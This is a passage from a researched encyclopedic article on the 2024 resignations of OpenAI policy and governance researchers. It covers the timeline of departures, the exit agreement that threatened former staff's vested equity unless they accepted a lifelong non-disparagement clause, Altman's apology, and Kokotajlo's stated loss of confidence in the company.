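# Resignations of OpenAI policy and governance researchers in 2024

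## OpenAI's policy and governance teams and the order of the 2024 departures

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, in a way that benefits everyone. Between April and the end of 2024, at least seven people who had studied AI policy and governance for the company left. In October OpenAI also disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which one of them, Miles Brundage, had led. Some of the seven warned about the company as they left, while others mostly thanked it. One, Daniel Kokotajlo, turned the resignations into a public dispute by refusing to sign exit papers that required him to promise not to criticise OpenAI in order to keep equity he had already earned.

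### A company under a nonprofit's control

OpenAI started in late 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, a limited partnership that capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit remained the controlling shareholder, according to NBC San Diego. The board that could dismiss the chief executive was therefore a charity's board, with a duty to the mission. *End of an Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete about Brundage's exit, quotes a post he wrote when the company announced the new arm. He wrote that the nonprofit status had been part of what attracted him, and that he had worried until he saw how many steps OpenAI had taken to stick to its mission.

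In November 2023 the board voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, over concerns about his candour, according to a New York Times story that the NZ Herald reprinted. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, voted for the dismissal. Altman had earlier rebuked another director, Helen Toner, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company, as Fortune (2024) recounted. After the dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back, and Brundage was among the earliest to sign. Altman returned within days, Sutskever reversed his position, and three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

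The nonprofit kept its legal control after that, but the crisis had shown that a board which used it might lose the whole workforce. The signatures are weaker evidence of what the staff thought about safety. People signed within days and with little information, and at least one signatory told Obsolete they later changed their mind. The workforce also changed quickly. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees by October 2024, so at least 930 of them, more than half, had joined after the crisis.

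### Four kinds of work

Press reports tended to describe everyone who left as a safety researcher. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, for instance, includes Rosie Campbell, who had led the Policy Frontiers team, among the departing "AI safety research personnel". The label obscures job differences that matter for almost every later argument about these resignations.

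Policy researchers study how companies should deploy AI and how governments should regulate it. Husan Chahal of OpenAI's Geopolitics Team described the job to Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, in a conversation whose transcript the Ministry of Digital Affairs published. The Geopolitics Team belonged to a larger Policy Research team, whose members examined OpenAI's present and possible effects on the world and recommended policies for dealing with advanced AI. They wrote for colleagues and for outside institutions. Chahal was interviewing Tang for a study that drew on officials in several countries, and warned in a passage on archive.tw that the results might never be published because of confidentiality clauses. The team did publish other work. Lawfare's *Sarah Shoker*, a profile of the team's leader, gives the example of a paper on confidence-building measures for AI. Such measures,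 which include hotlines, help rival states avoid misreading each other.

Governance research overlaps with this but looks further ahead, to the rules and institutions that future AI systems would require. It relies on forecasting because a law that takes six years to pass does little about a problem that arrives in three. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. In an earlier job at an AI safety organisation, he had predicted AGI for around 2050; by June 2024 he gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2027.

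The researchers debated how much weight to give such dates. Brundage used to argue that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of people's time, since many sensible policies stay the same whatever the exact timeline. In his farewell essay, he wrote that he had changed his mind by 2024 because most policymakers will not act unless they think an issue is urgent, and someone has to give them credible reasons to think so.

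Public affairs and lobbying staff represent the company to governments. James Hairston, who led international policy at OpenAI, also met Tang. In SayIt's *2024-03-19 Conversation with OpenAI* (2024), a transcript of one of their calls, he introduces a colleague, Sandy Kunvatanagarn, who was to lead the company's work in Asia from Singapore. The minister therefore dealt with both a researcher who wanted material for a study and a public affairs team that wanted a working relationship. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety requirements on developers of the most powerful models, is a plainer case of lobbying. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Lobbyists defend the company's position, whereas researchers are supposed to be free to reach the opposite one. Kokotajlo took the opposite position on the bill after leaving OpenAI. Goldman (2024) reported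 in *Exodus at OpenAI* that he and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints about it did not seem to be in good faith.

Both of these jobs are called "policy" work. Chris Lehane, the political strategist profiled in Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, leads what OpenAI calls its policy team, and his job is advocacy.

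Technical alignment researchers work on the models themselves to make them do what people intend. At OpenAI, much of this work was done by the Superalignment team, which Sutskever led with Jan Leike and which the company dissolved in May 2024. *OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Leike's parting statement in full. The statement lists his group's work, including InstructGPT, a language model that learned from people's ratings of its answers. It also lists "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI on work too hard for people to check unaided, and "weak-to-strong generalization", a study of whether a weaker model can usefully supervise the training of a stronger one. Such work produces training methods and measurements, whereas policy research produces recommendations, which take effect only if an executive or a legislator adopts them.

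Some people moved between these teams. Campbell arrived in 2021 to set up safety processes for the service that lets other firms use OpenAI's models, and later moved to policy research. Steven Adler ran tests for dangerous capabilities before he worked on AGI readiness. Yonadav Shavit moved from technical policy research to the national security policy staff, where he handled relations with government AI institutes. His MATS profile, *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, shows him still at the company after two years.

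### From Policy to AGI Readiness

Brundage's title changed as the team's work did. He joined OpenAI in 2018 from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, as a research scientist on the Policy team. He then became Head of Policy Research and, finally, Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. He writes in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he advised the executives and the board in that last role. He used "AGI readiness" to mean readiness to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially, and he considered the company's readiness and the world's separately.

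Geopolitics was part of Policy Research, one of the two teams Brundage led. Economic Research, under Pamela Mishkin, was a sub-team of the other, AGI Readiness, until shortly before that team ended. Richard Ngo, a governance researcher at OpenAI since 2021, reported to Brundage. Press accounts describe Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe as members of a governance team, which is why Lawfare distinguishes them from the Superalignment staff.

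Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme and driving its first several system cards, though he presents this as his own view of his work. Both became part of how OpenAI released its products. In external red teaming, a company invites outsiders, such as specialists in chemistry or cybersecurity, to attack a model before release and record what harmful things they can get it to do. A system card is a document that OpenAI publishes with a model to set out what testers found, including the red teamers, and what the company did about it. Outsiders can then check the next release against this written record.

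O'Keefe's profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, *Cullen O'Keefe*) features two papers from the fields Brundage names. One of them, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, deals with compute governance, which means steering AI through the hardware it needs. The reasoning is that most of the recent progress in AI has come from training models with more and more computing power. Unlike software or talent, chips are physical, so a government can find them, count them and withhold them from a buyer, and very few firms can make them. A state that wants to know who can build a dangerous system, or to stop someone from building one, can therefore start with the chips. The summary on the profile adds that governing compute could itself introduce new risks. Brundage had a more practical worry in 2024, that the US office overseeing chip exports had far too few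 people and too little money for the job.

*Frontier AI Regulation* concerns "frontier" models, the most capable ones of their time. Brundage argues for regulating them in his farewell essay. A company bears only part of the harm its model does, so it will tend to spend less on safety than society would want. It also cannot easily verify how careful its rivals are, so it suspects them of cutting corners and is tempted to do the same. Rules that bind every company, with some way to check compliance, would weaken both pressures. He grants that commercial incentives sometimes favour safety, but thinks it irresponsible to rely on them, especially for risks that are new, diffuse, or unlikely but very large.

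According to Goldman, prominent AI scientists including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the safety community's fears overblown. They thought AGI was decades away and expected laws aimed at such risks to stifle innovation and punish the makers of models. They wanted regulators to focus instead on how people use the models. Their objection weakens the argument about catastrophic scenarios more than the one about corner-cutting, since Brundage's examples include biased and invented answers, which existing models already gave.

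The group later studied a wider range of subjects. Adler led research into personhood credentials, which let people prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. Campbell worked on the governance of AI agents and on the possibility of digital sentience, which few companies paid anyone to study.

Earlier policy authors had also left OpenAI. A February 2019 paper on the policy implications of GPT-2, an early language model, had seven authors, including Brundage. Three of the others, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded the rival company Anthropic. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that, of 29 authors then at OpenAI, about five remained in October 2024. Obsolete acknowledges that five years is a long time at a start-up, and without a figure for other departments, it is unclear whether policy authors left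 any faster than their colleagues.

### The order of the departures

Several accounts of the 2024 departures get dates wrong because a resignation can have up to three: the day a person gives notice, the last day at work and the day the public hears. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May, according to her own post, cited in The Mainstream's *Policy researcher Gretchen Kruege exits OpenAI citing concerns overs transparency*. She announced it on 22 May. Sutskever and Leike had dominated the news for a week by then, so she appeared to be following them, but she had resigned some hours before their departures became known. Business Insider included this in the headline of *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024).

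Adler stopped work in mid-November 2024, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025), but did not announce his departure publicly until 27 January 2025. Nolan (2025) therefore reported "another" safety researcher's exit more than two months after it happened. Brundage, by contrast, announced his departure two days before his last day.

O'Keefe left much more quietly. Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe* uses his LinkedIn profile to date his exit to April 2024, after more than four years at OpenAI. Ngo's departure date comes from Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, and the dates for Sutskever and Leike come from Fortune (2024) and Leike's own statement.

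| Person | Kind of work, team and role | Resigned or left | Made public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Alignment: research engineer, Superalignment | 15 February 2024 | By May 2024 | thezvi |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Alignment: researcher | 11 April 2024 (dismissal) | By May 2024 | thezvi |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance: researcher and forecaster | April 2024, by the 18th | April 2024 | thezvi |
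| Cullen O'Keefe | Governance: legal and policy researcher | April 2024 | By May 2024 | Gizmodo |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy: researcher | 14 May 2024 (notice) | 22 May 2024 | The Mainstream |
| Ilya Sutskever | Alignment: chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | May 2024 | 14 May 2024 | Fortune |
| Jan Leike | Alignment: head of alignment, co-head of Superalignment | 16 May 2024 (last day) | 14 May 2024 | thezvi |
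| Miles Brundage | Policy: Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | 25 October 2024 (last day) | 23 October 2024 | Fortune |
| Richard Ngo | Governance: researcher under Brundage | November 2024 | 13 November 2024 | Transformer |
| Steven Adler | Policy and safety: last worked on AGI readiness | Mid-November 2024 | 27 January 2025 | NDTV |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy: former lead of Policy Frontiers | Late 2024, after Brundage | In her last week | PC Gamer |

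Aschenbrenner did not resign. OpenAI dismissed him, together with another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak of confidential information.

An eighth policy researcher, Girish Sastry, probably also left in 2024. He worked on forecasting, compute governance and security policy in the Policy Research team, according to MATS's *Girish Sastry*. Fortune (2025) lists him among twelve former employees behind a court filing of April 2025, six of whom, including Sastry, had done policy or governance research. The Decoder says the twelve worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, so Sastry left no later than 2024 but may have left earlier. Sarah Shoker does not belong on the 2024 list. She writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that she led the Geopolitics Team for about three years, moved through two other teams and left in June 2025. Two executives,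 Chris Clark, head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives, and Sherry Lachman, head of social impact, left in the spring of 2024. They held posts close to policy but were not researchers.

The best-known figure for that year's departures covers AGI safety staff in general, so it cannot serve as a count of policy researchers. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, about 16 remained. Obsolete later repeated this as "more than half" having left, but 14 out of 30 is a little under half. The figure is one former employee's estimate, and the people Goldman names alongside it, such as the co-founder John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, were technical staff.

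Policy and governance staff left in two clusters, one in spring and one in autumn, and technical staff left during the summer between them. Kokotajlo and O'Keefe left weeks before Sutskever and Leike, and Krueger gave notice before the news about Sutskever and Leike came out, so the collapse of Superalignment cannot have caused the spring resignations. The reasons for the autumn resignations are less clear. Ngo, Adler and Campbell all left within weeks of Brundage, who had been Ngo's manager and had worked closely with Campbell, while the company was dividing up Brundage's team. The dates alone don't show how much each resignation was due to losing a manager, losing a team, or doubts that had been building for a year.

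## The exit agreement and the threat to vested equity

Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, described the papers in an article on 17 May 2024 and published leaked copies on 22 May. By 23 May OpenAI had apologised, dropped the ban on criticism from its standard papers and told former employees that, with some exceptions, it would not enforce the ban. Kokotajlo kept his equity, although many accounts still report that he forfeited it.

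### Five terms under one name

The exit package combined several terms, and a person could be free of one while still bound by others. Reports and forum posts often called the whole package an "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement), though that name describes only part of it.

Cancelling vested equity means taking back a share in the company that an employee has already earned. Start-ups usually grant equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages. If a company grants someone 1,000 units over four years and that person resigns after two, the 500 unvested units are normally forfeited. The dispute at OpenAI concerned vested equity, the other 500 units in this example. According to Vox, employees tend to think of vested equity the way they think of salary already paid.

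*Exclusion from tender offers* leaves the units in the employee's name but stops the employee from selling them. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, when the company let holders sell.

A *non-disparagement clause* is a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI's clause applied for life.

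A *confidentiality obligation* covers the company's private information but doesn't restrict opinions. A former researcher who calls OpenAI's published safety policy too weak breaks a non-disparagement clause but reveals nothing confidential. Publishing the test results of an unreleased model breaks confidentiality even if the researcher praises them.

Finally, Piper found that signers would violate the agreement even by acknowledging that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was keeping quiet by choice or because of the agreement.

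Even well-informed people confused vested with unvested equity. On the forum LessWrong, the user simeon_c suggested that donors compensate Kokotajlo for what he had given up. One commenter assumed that he must have lost unvested equity, since companies normally offer extra severance in exchange for signing exit papers and leave vested equity alone. The commenter later added a correction after learning how OpenAI's terms worked.

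Another commenter in the thread had signed OpenAI NDAs about three times, once for a month's work there, once for an event and once to give a talk. He thought such agreements were reasonable but saw non-disparagement agreements, especially secret ones, as a much bigger problem. Someone replied that people who are unsure what an NDA covers tend to share almost nothing about the company. If so, lifting the ban on criticism would free former staff less than it appears to, because they would still be bound by confidentiality terms, which many would interpret cautiously.

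### From the job offer to the exit papers

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units of a holding company called Aestas, which gave them a claim on future profits. OpenAI's offboarding letter cites Section 4 of the employee's Unit Grant Agreements, which required anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them.

An employee who read this on joining had little reason to worry, because people who sign a general release usually give up only the right to sue, for instance over unpaid wages or discrimination. The employee had no easy way to find out that OpenAI's version was different, because former colleagues who had signed it could not mention it.

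OpenAI's exit document went much further than a waiver of claims. It contained the lifelong non-disparagement clause, the secrecy term, a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff, and a broad promise not to interfere with its business. In return, signers kept their already vested units. Piper wrote that this was when she realised OpenAI had crossed a line that many people in the technology industry consider close to sacred.

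OpenAI also gave people much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and was told that the release had to be signed within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing could affect the person's equity and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

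The 60-day limit came from the grant agreement, but the seven-day limit came only from the exit documents. For someone who left on 1 April, the papers might have expired on 8 April, but the contractual deadline would have been 31 May. The company could issue new papers after the first set lapsed, and did so for at least one man who had declined to sign. An employee without a lawyer was unlikely to work this out in a week, particularly while the company was sending emails warning about the equity.

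A seven-day deadline may have satisfied California law, which requires employers to give departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. US federal law sets a longer minimum, generally 21 days, when a worker aged 40 or over gives up age-discrimination claims. Even if the deadline was lawful, it may still have been unfair, because the decision could involve millions of dollars and a lifelong promise.

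The holding company's own documents, dated 10 April 2023, supported the letter and the release. They included OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Vox reported that the incorporation documents signed that day repeated the 60-day condition and gave OpenAI two further powers. One let the company, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. This power could have applied to a dismissed researcher such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, whether or not he signed his exit papers. The other let the company decide who could take part in tender offers.

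OpenAI turned to this control over sales when one former employee resisted. After he declined to sign the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, the company stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity. It instead warned in new documents that people who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Vox did not name the man or report anything that identifies him as Kokotajlo.

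### What equity is worth without a buyer

Exclusion from sales might not be much milder than cancellation, because there are few ways to get money out of a share in a private company.

The most obvious way to get money from vested equity is to sell it. In a notice about unauthorised sales, however, OpenAI (2025) explained that nobody may transfer its equity without its written consent and that any transfer without it is void. The rule also covers pledges, so a holder cannot use the units as security for a loan unless the company agrees. A holder could instead wait for a share of the profits, but a warning on the front page of the Aestas agreement says that the company may never make a profit and has no duty to. It may put all its cash back into research, with no obligation to unit holders.

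Excluding a former employee from tender offers can reduce what her vested units are worth to her, even though OpenAI can truthfully say it has taken none of them. Suppose two former employees each hold units worth $1 million at the latest tender price. One sells and receives $1 million before tax. The company excludes the other, who thinks she has a one-in-five chance of ever selling at that price. Her units then have an expected value to her of $200,000, and less once she accounts for the years of waiting.

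Equity excluded from tender offers still has value, because its owner might be able to sell it if OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, possibly at a much higher price. The threat of exclusion therefore weakens as a listing comes closer. But in the spring of 2024 OpenAI had announced no listing, and the possibility of a later sale didn't help someone who needed money then for a house deposit or a lawyer's fee.

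Waiting for access to vested equity is uncomfortable even for former employees who have no quarrel with OpenAI. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a start-up and still had vested equity locked up in OpenAI. He called it a "huge proportion of my net worth" and worried about what would happen to it. People in that position have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI whether or not anyone threatens them.

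### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He told simeon_c and others in the forum thread that he refused to sign because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company in future. He did not yet know what he would want to say, and media attention scared him a little. He also pointed out that he was not completely free to speak, since he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined, though refusing to sign avoided adding to them.

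He wrote that it was unclear how to value the equity, but that it would probably have been at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. In reply to another user, he clarified that this net worth included the equity, as if a family had given up $85 and had $15 left.

Kokotajlo confirmed that the equity he stood to lose by refusing to sign was 85 per cent of everything his family had. If it was worth $1.7 million, a figure often cited in his case, the family had $2 million in total and would have been left with $0.3 million. Had the equity instead equalled 85 per cent of what remained, they would still have had $2 million after losing it. Time put the equity at about $2 million, which implies a total of roughly $2.35 million, of which the family would have kept $0.35 million.

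These sums assume that no tax was due, that the 85 per cent figure is exact, and that Kokotajlo could have sold every unit at the price behind the estimate. If the units had sold for half that price and the family's other $0.3 million had stayed the same, the equity would still have made up about 74 per cent of the total. The exact dollar figure is therefore less reliable than the general point that he was prepared to lose most of his family's savings.

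Kokotajlo wrote that he did not know whether refusing to sign had been worth it. Someone in the thread asked whether he could have done more good by signing, keeping the money and giving it away. Someone replied that anyone who has signed an NDA with a major AI company, and especially a non-disparagement agreement, should probably not hold a leadership or policy position in AI safety. By that standard, signing would have made Kokotajlo much less useful. The argument is stronger for a policy researcher than for most engineers, since governments and the public need to know that someone advising them about AI companies is free to share bad news about a former employer.

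The discussion also covered how donors could help people who left later. simeon_c wanted to reimburse part of Kokotajlo's loss, to reward him and make it easier for others to refuse. Another user thought it might be better to pay for a lawsuit, because reimbursement helps only people who know it is available, whereas a ruling against OpenAI would protect every former employee. A ruling would also prevent OpenAI from keeping the equity while donors covered the cost.

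Kokotajlo confirmed in May that he still had his vested equity, so there was no loss to reimburse. Piper had written on 17 May that Kokotajlo had to surrender what was likely a huge sum, and he had referred to "the equity I gave up". But the contractual deadline had not passed. He left in April, no later than the 18th, so if the 60 days ran from his departure, they ended between 31 May and 17 June. On 22 May, OpenAI announced that it would not take vested equity from anyone, including people who had refused to sign.

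OpenAI withdrew the threat before the deadline arrived, so "forfeiture" is the wrong word for what happened. simeon_c later credited Piper's reporting with pushing OpenAI to "give back" the units, which is closer but still suggests that the company had already taken them. Kokotajlo had every reason to think the money was gone when he refused, so the withdrawal does not make his decision any less costly.

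### Whether OpenAI could have enforced the promise

OpenAI backed down before any court ruled on the terms. Many people concluded at the time that the non-disparagement clause had never been binding, mostly because signers received nothing new in exchange for it. The argument draws on a basic doctrine of contract law, consideration, and has three premises:

1. A promise is binding as a contract only if the person making it gets something in return, and something the other side already owes does not count.
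2. By the time employees left, OpenAI already owed them their vested units.
3. Keeping those units was all that OpenAI offered in exchange for the promise not to criticise it.

If all three hold, the signers got nothing for their promise and OpenAI could not have enforced it.

The first premise is widely accepted. Lawyers call its second half the pre-existing duty rule, which exists partly to stop people from demanding extra concessions for doing what they already agreed to do. There are exceptions, such as when the two sides honestly disagree about what is owed and reach a settlement.

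OpenAI's best reply would have been that employees never fully owned their "vested" units. The grant agreement required them to sign a release within 60 days to keep the units. On this view, the company owed the units only to people who had signed, and signing was part of what employees had originally agreed to in exchange for the grant.

That reply justifies less than OpenAI asked for. The offboarding letter describes the condition as signing a release of claims. A tenant might agree to sign a checkout form to get a deposit back, then find that the landlord's form includes a promise never to review the building. The tenant's agreement does not let the landlord put whatever he likes in the form. Similarly, an employee might have owed OpenAI a waiver of legal claims without owing it a lifetime of silence. Much would depend on how the underlying contracts defined the release, particularly whether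 they let OpenAI choose its form.

The law of Delaware, where Aestas is registered, might have helped OpenAI. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, decided in January 2024, the state's supreme court allowed a partnership to withhold payments from former partners who later competed with it, because they had accepted that condition in the partnership agreement. OpenAI could have argued that its staff had likewise accepted a condition on their equity. The comparison is weakened, however, by the fact that Cantor's partners could read the restriction before they agreed to it, while OpenAI's employees saw the non-disparagement clause only when they were leaving. A court in California, where OpenAI is based, might also have insisted on applying its own law.

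The third premise seems sound for the original papers, which named the vested units as the consideration, but weaker for the later version. OpenAI had reserved the right to decide who could join a tender offer, so it did not clearly owe any former employee a place in one, and access to future sales could count as new consideration. If so, the switch from cancelling units to excluding their holders from sales gave OpenAI a better legal argument while putting much the same pressure on the employee. A court might still have asked whether OpenAI was using its discretion in good faith, since its apparent purpose was to obtain a signature rather than to run an orderly sale.

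The argument seems strong against the non-disparagement clause in the original papers, but weaker against a plain waiver of claims or a threat of exclusion from sales. Chambord Benton-Hayes, one of four experts in employment and labour law whom Vox consulted, called the threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Her remark shows how far OpenAI had departed from normal practice, but does not settle whether a court would have enforced the papers. Contract law was also not the only possible obstacle, since whistleblowers later complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements.

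A clause that no judge would uphold can still keep people quiet if challenging it is expensive enough, so a good legal argument was only partly reassuring to someone with a week to decide. If a lawyer had given Kokotajlo an 80 per cent chance of winning in court, refusing to sign with $1.7 million at stake would still have meant an expected loss of $340,000, plus legal fees and perhaps years of litigation against a company valued at some $80 billion.

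### Altman's apology and the signatures

In OpenAI's first response to the reporting, on 17 May, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

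The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* reproduces a statement Altman made the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but admitted that earlier exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He wrote that the provision should never have been there, that he was embarrassed, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the team had spent about the past month fixing the standard papers, and invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

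The complaint was that OpenAI had used the possibility of losing equity to get signatures, and it holds even if the company never took anyone's equity. That claim may well be true, as Vox's reporting contains no case in which it did. But if nearly everyone signs, the company has no need to cancel any equity. The same forum post made this point within hours, arguing that OpenAI's integrity should be judged by whether it had made the threat.

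Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to assess. The documents that Vox published on 22 May connect several executives to the terms. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the restrictive release. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents, and all three signatures on the page that Piper found were his.

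Gizmodo took this to suggest that Altman did know. The signatures show only that he approved documents giving OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity, and that he was responsible for their contents. Chief executives do sign long corporate documents without reading every clause, and his signature from April 2023 is not direct evidence that he knew what staff were telling departing employees a year later. But it does make his apology incomplete, because he described a provision in the exit papers without mentioning that he had signed founding documents containing the same provision for the company that held everyone's equity.

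Kwon's position is more awkward, since the letter he signed states the condition plainly. In a message to staff that was leaked to Vox, he acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019. He also wrote that the team had caught it about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault. That would put the discovery in April 2024, yet a release dated 29 April, with Lightcap's signature, still contained the old terms. Perhaps a correction had not yet reached the people who prepared the papers. Even so, executives who knew of the mistake could have told departing staff immediately that their equity was safe, without waiting for lawyers to finish a new form.

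Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly, but Kwon said it was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem as quickly as possible.

### The release of former staff

Altman's offer of 18 May left it to former employees to approach him one at a time and trust him to release them from an agreement they had promised not to acknowledge. The offer was addressed to those who had signed, so it left out Kokotajlo, who had not, as a user in the LessWrong thread pointed out to him.

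The statement that OpenAI gave Vox on 22 May was much broader. The company promised never to take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed their departure papers. It undertook to remove non-disparagement clauses from the standard papers and to release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A memo to former employees followed on 23 May. It confirmed that OpenAI had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, regardless of whether the recipient had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. (Non-solicitation is the promise not to recruit the company's staff.)

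In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. There is a reasonable case for treating these clauses differently, because someone who negotiated one may value the protection, and OpenAI could not fairly release itself from its own promise without asking. But it could have offered everyone with a mutual clause the choice of ending it. The exception probably mattered most for senior people, who were more likely to have had lawyers and the bargaining power to demand something in return. They were also likely to know the most about how the company made its decisions. OpenAI did not say how many former employees the exception covered.

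Some observers doubted that the release was legally binding, because former employees gave OpenAI nothing in exchange for it. The original promise raised a similar problem. However, under promissory estoppel, courts can hold someone to a promise that another person has reasonably relied on. A former employee who criticised OpenAI after receiving the memo would therefore have had a good defence if the company had sued. The public embarrassment of suing would also have been a deterrent.

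The more serious gap concerned equity sales. Vox had asked whether OpenAI had excluded, or planned to exclude, former employees from tender offers. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. That reply covers people who join a competitor, but it does not rule out excluding someone for refusing to sign a document or for criticising the company. Piper urged OpenAI to commit explicitly to not excluding people for those reasons.

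| Term | Before the reporting | After 23 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling vested equity | OpenAI threatened it if people did not sign within 60 days | OpenAI promised not to do it, whether or not people had signed |
| Exclusion from tender offers | OpenAI threatened at least one former employee with it | No explicit promise to people who refused to sign or who criticised the company |
| Non-disparagement | The standard release contained a lifelong clause | OpenAI dropped the clause and released signers, except where it was mutual |
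| Confidentiality | Staff accepted it on joining | Remained in force |
| Secrecy about the agreement | Signers could not acknowledge that it existed | No mention in the public statement, though the papers were by then on Vox's website |

Most former employees could now criticise OpenAI without breaking a contract or risking the cancellation of their units. But OpenAI still had the final decision on whether those who held equity could sell it, under the incorporation documents that Vox had published.

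## Lost confidence in the company: Kokotajlo and Krueger

Kokotajlo was willing to give up most of his family's money to stay free to criticise OpenAI, but he publicly described only one specific incident. Krueger, who resigned about a month after him, described none. Both objected to how OpenAI was run and where that might lead. These objections are harder for outsiders to check than an accusation of misconduct.

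A person resigns over *lost confidence* when she no longer believes that an organisation's leaders will act well in future. For example, a mechanic might leave an airline because she expects managers to skip inspections once the busy season starts. No record can prove her right yet, and a promise to inspect every aircraft won't bring her back, because she no longer believes the managers' promises. If she left because her manager faked an inspection record, she would instead be reporting wrongdoing, and an investigator could look for the record. If she left because the manager cleared one aircraft that she thought unfit to fly, she would be disputing a single decision, which the airline could reverse by grounding the aircraft.

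### Kokotajlo's explanation

In his shortest explanation, a sentence on his LessWrong profile quoted by Gizmodo, Kokotajlo wrote that he quit OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the ...". His concern there was the company's future conduct, and he did not accuse anyone in that sentence of having broken a rule.

He told Vox in May 2024 that he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but had slowly concluded that it would not (*Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*). In a statement of 4 June, reproduced in full in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he said he had hoped the company would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but it "never made this pivot". He thought other people had started resigning when they realised this too.

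Kokotajlo's complaint was therefore that OpenAI's safety work had not grown with its models. Joining in 2022 was consistent with that complaint, even if he already thought the safety work too small, as long as he expected it to grow.

In 2023 Kokotajlo urged Altman to "pivot to safety" by spending more time and resources on guarding against AI's risks rather than on improving the models, according to a New York Times article by Kevin Roose that JL (2024) reposted. He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. This is only Kokotajlo's account of a private conversation. If it is accurate, it helps explain how a disagreement about priorities became distrust, because Kokotajlo would have had reason to doubt anything Altman agreed to later.

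In his farewell email to his team, quoted in the same article, he warned that neither the world nor OpenAI was ready, and that the company was rushing forward and rationalising its actions.

By August, Kokotajlo's wording had become harsher. In a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, quoted by The Decoder, he and his co-signatory wrote that they had resigned after losing trust that OpenAI would develop its AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly". The sentence on his profile does not mention honesty. Between the two statements, OpenAI's executives had said they did not know about the exit terms, and Kokotajlo had called it concerning that people who signed off on those policies would say this. Part of the August wording may therefore reflect what he saw after he left.

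Kokotajlo could not give all his evidence because his confidentiality obligations still applied, as The Decoder pointed out in May. He could say that he had lost trust in OpenAI, but not necessarily describe any meeting or document that caused it.

### From past conduct to conduct near AGI

Kokotajlo did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but his statements suggest one like this:

1. A company can develop AGI responsibly only if it puts much more into safety as its systems become more capable.
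2. OpenAI's systems became much more capable while he worked there, but its leaders did not make that change, even when he asked for it.
3. Profit and excitement about the technology held them back, and will be at least as strong near AGI.
4. No outside authority is likely to force the change in time.
5. OpenAI will therefore probably not behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

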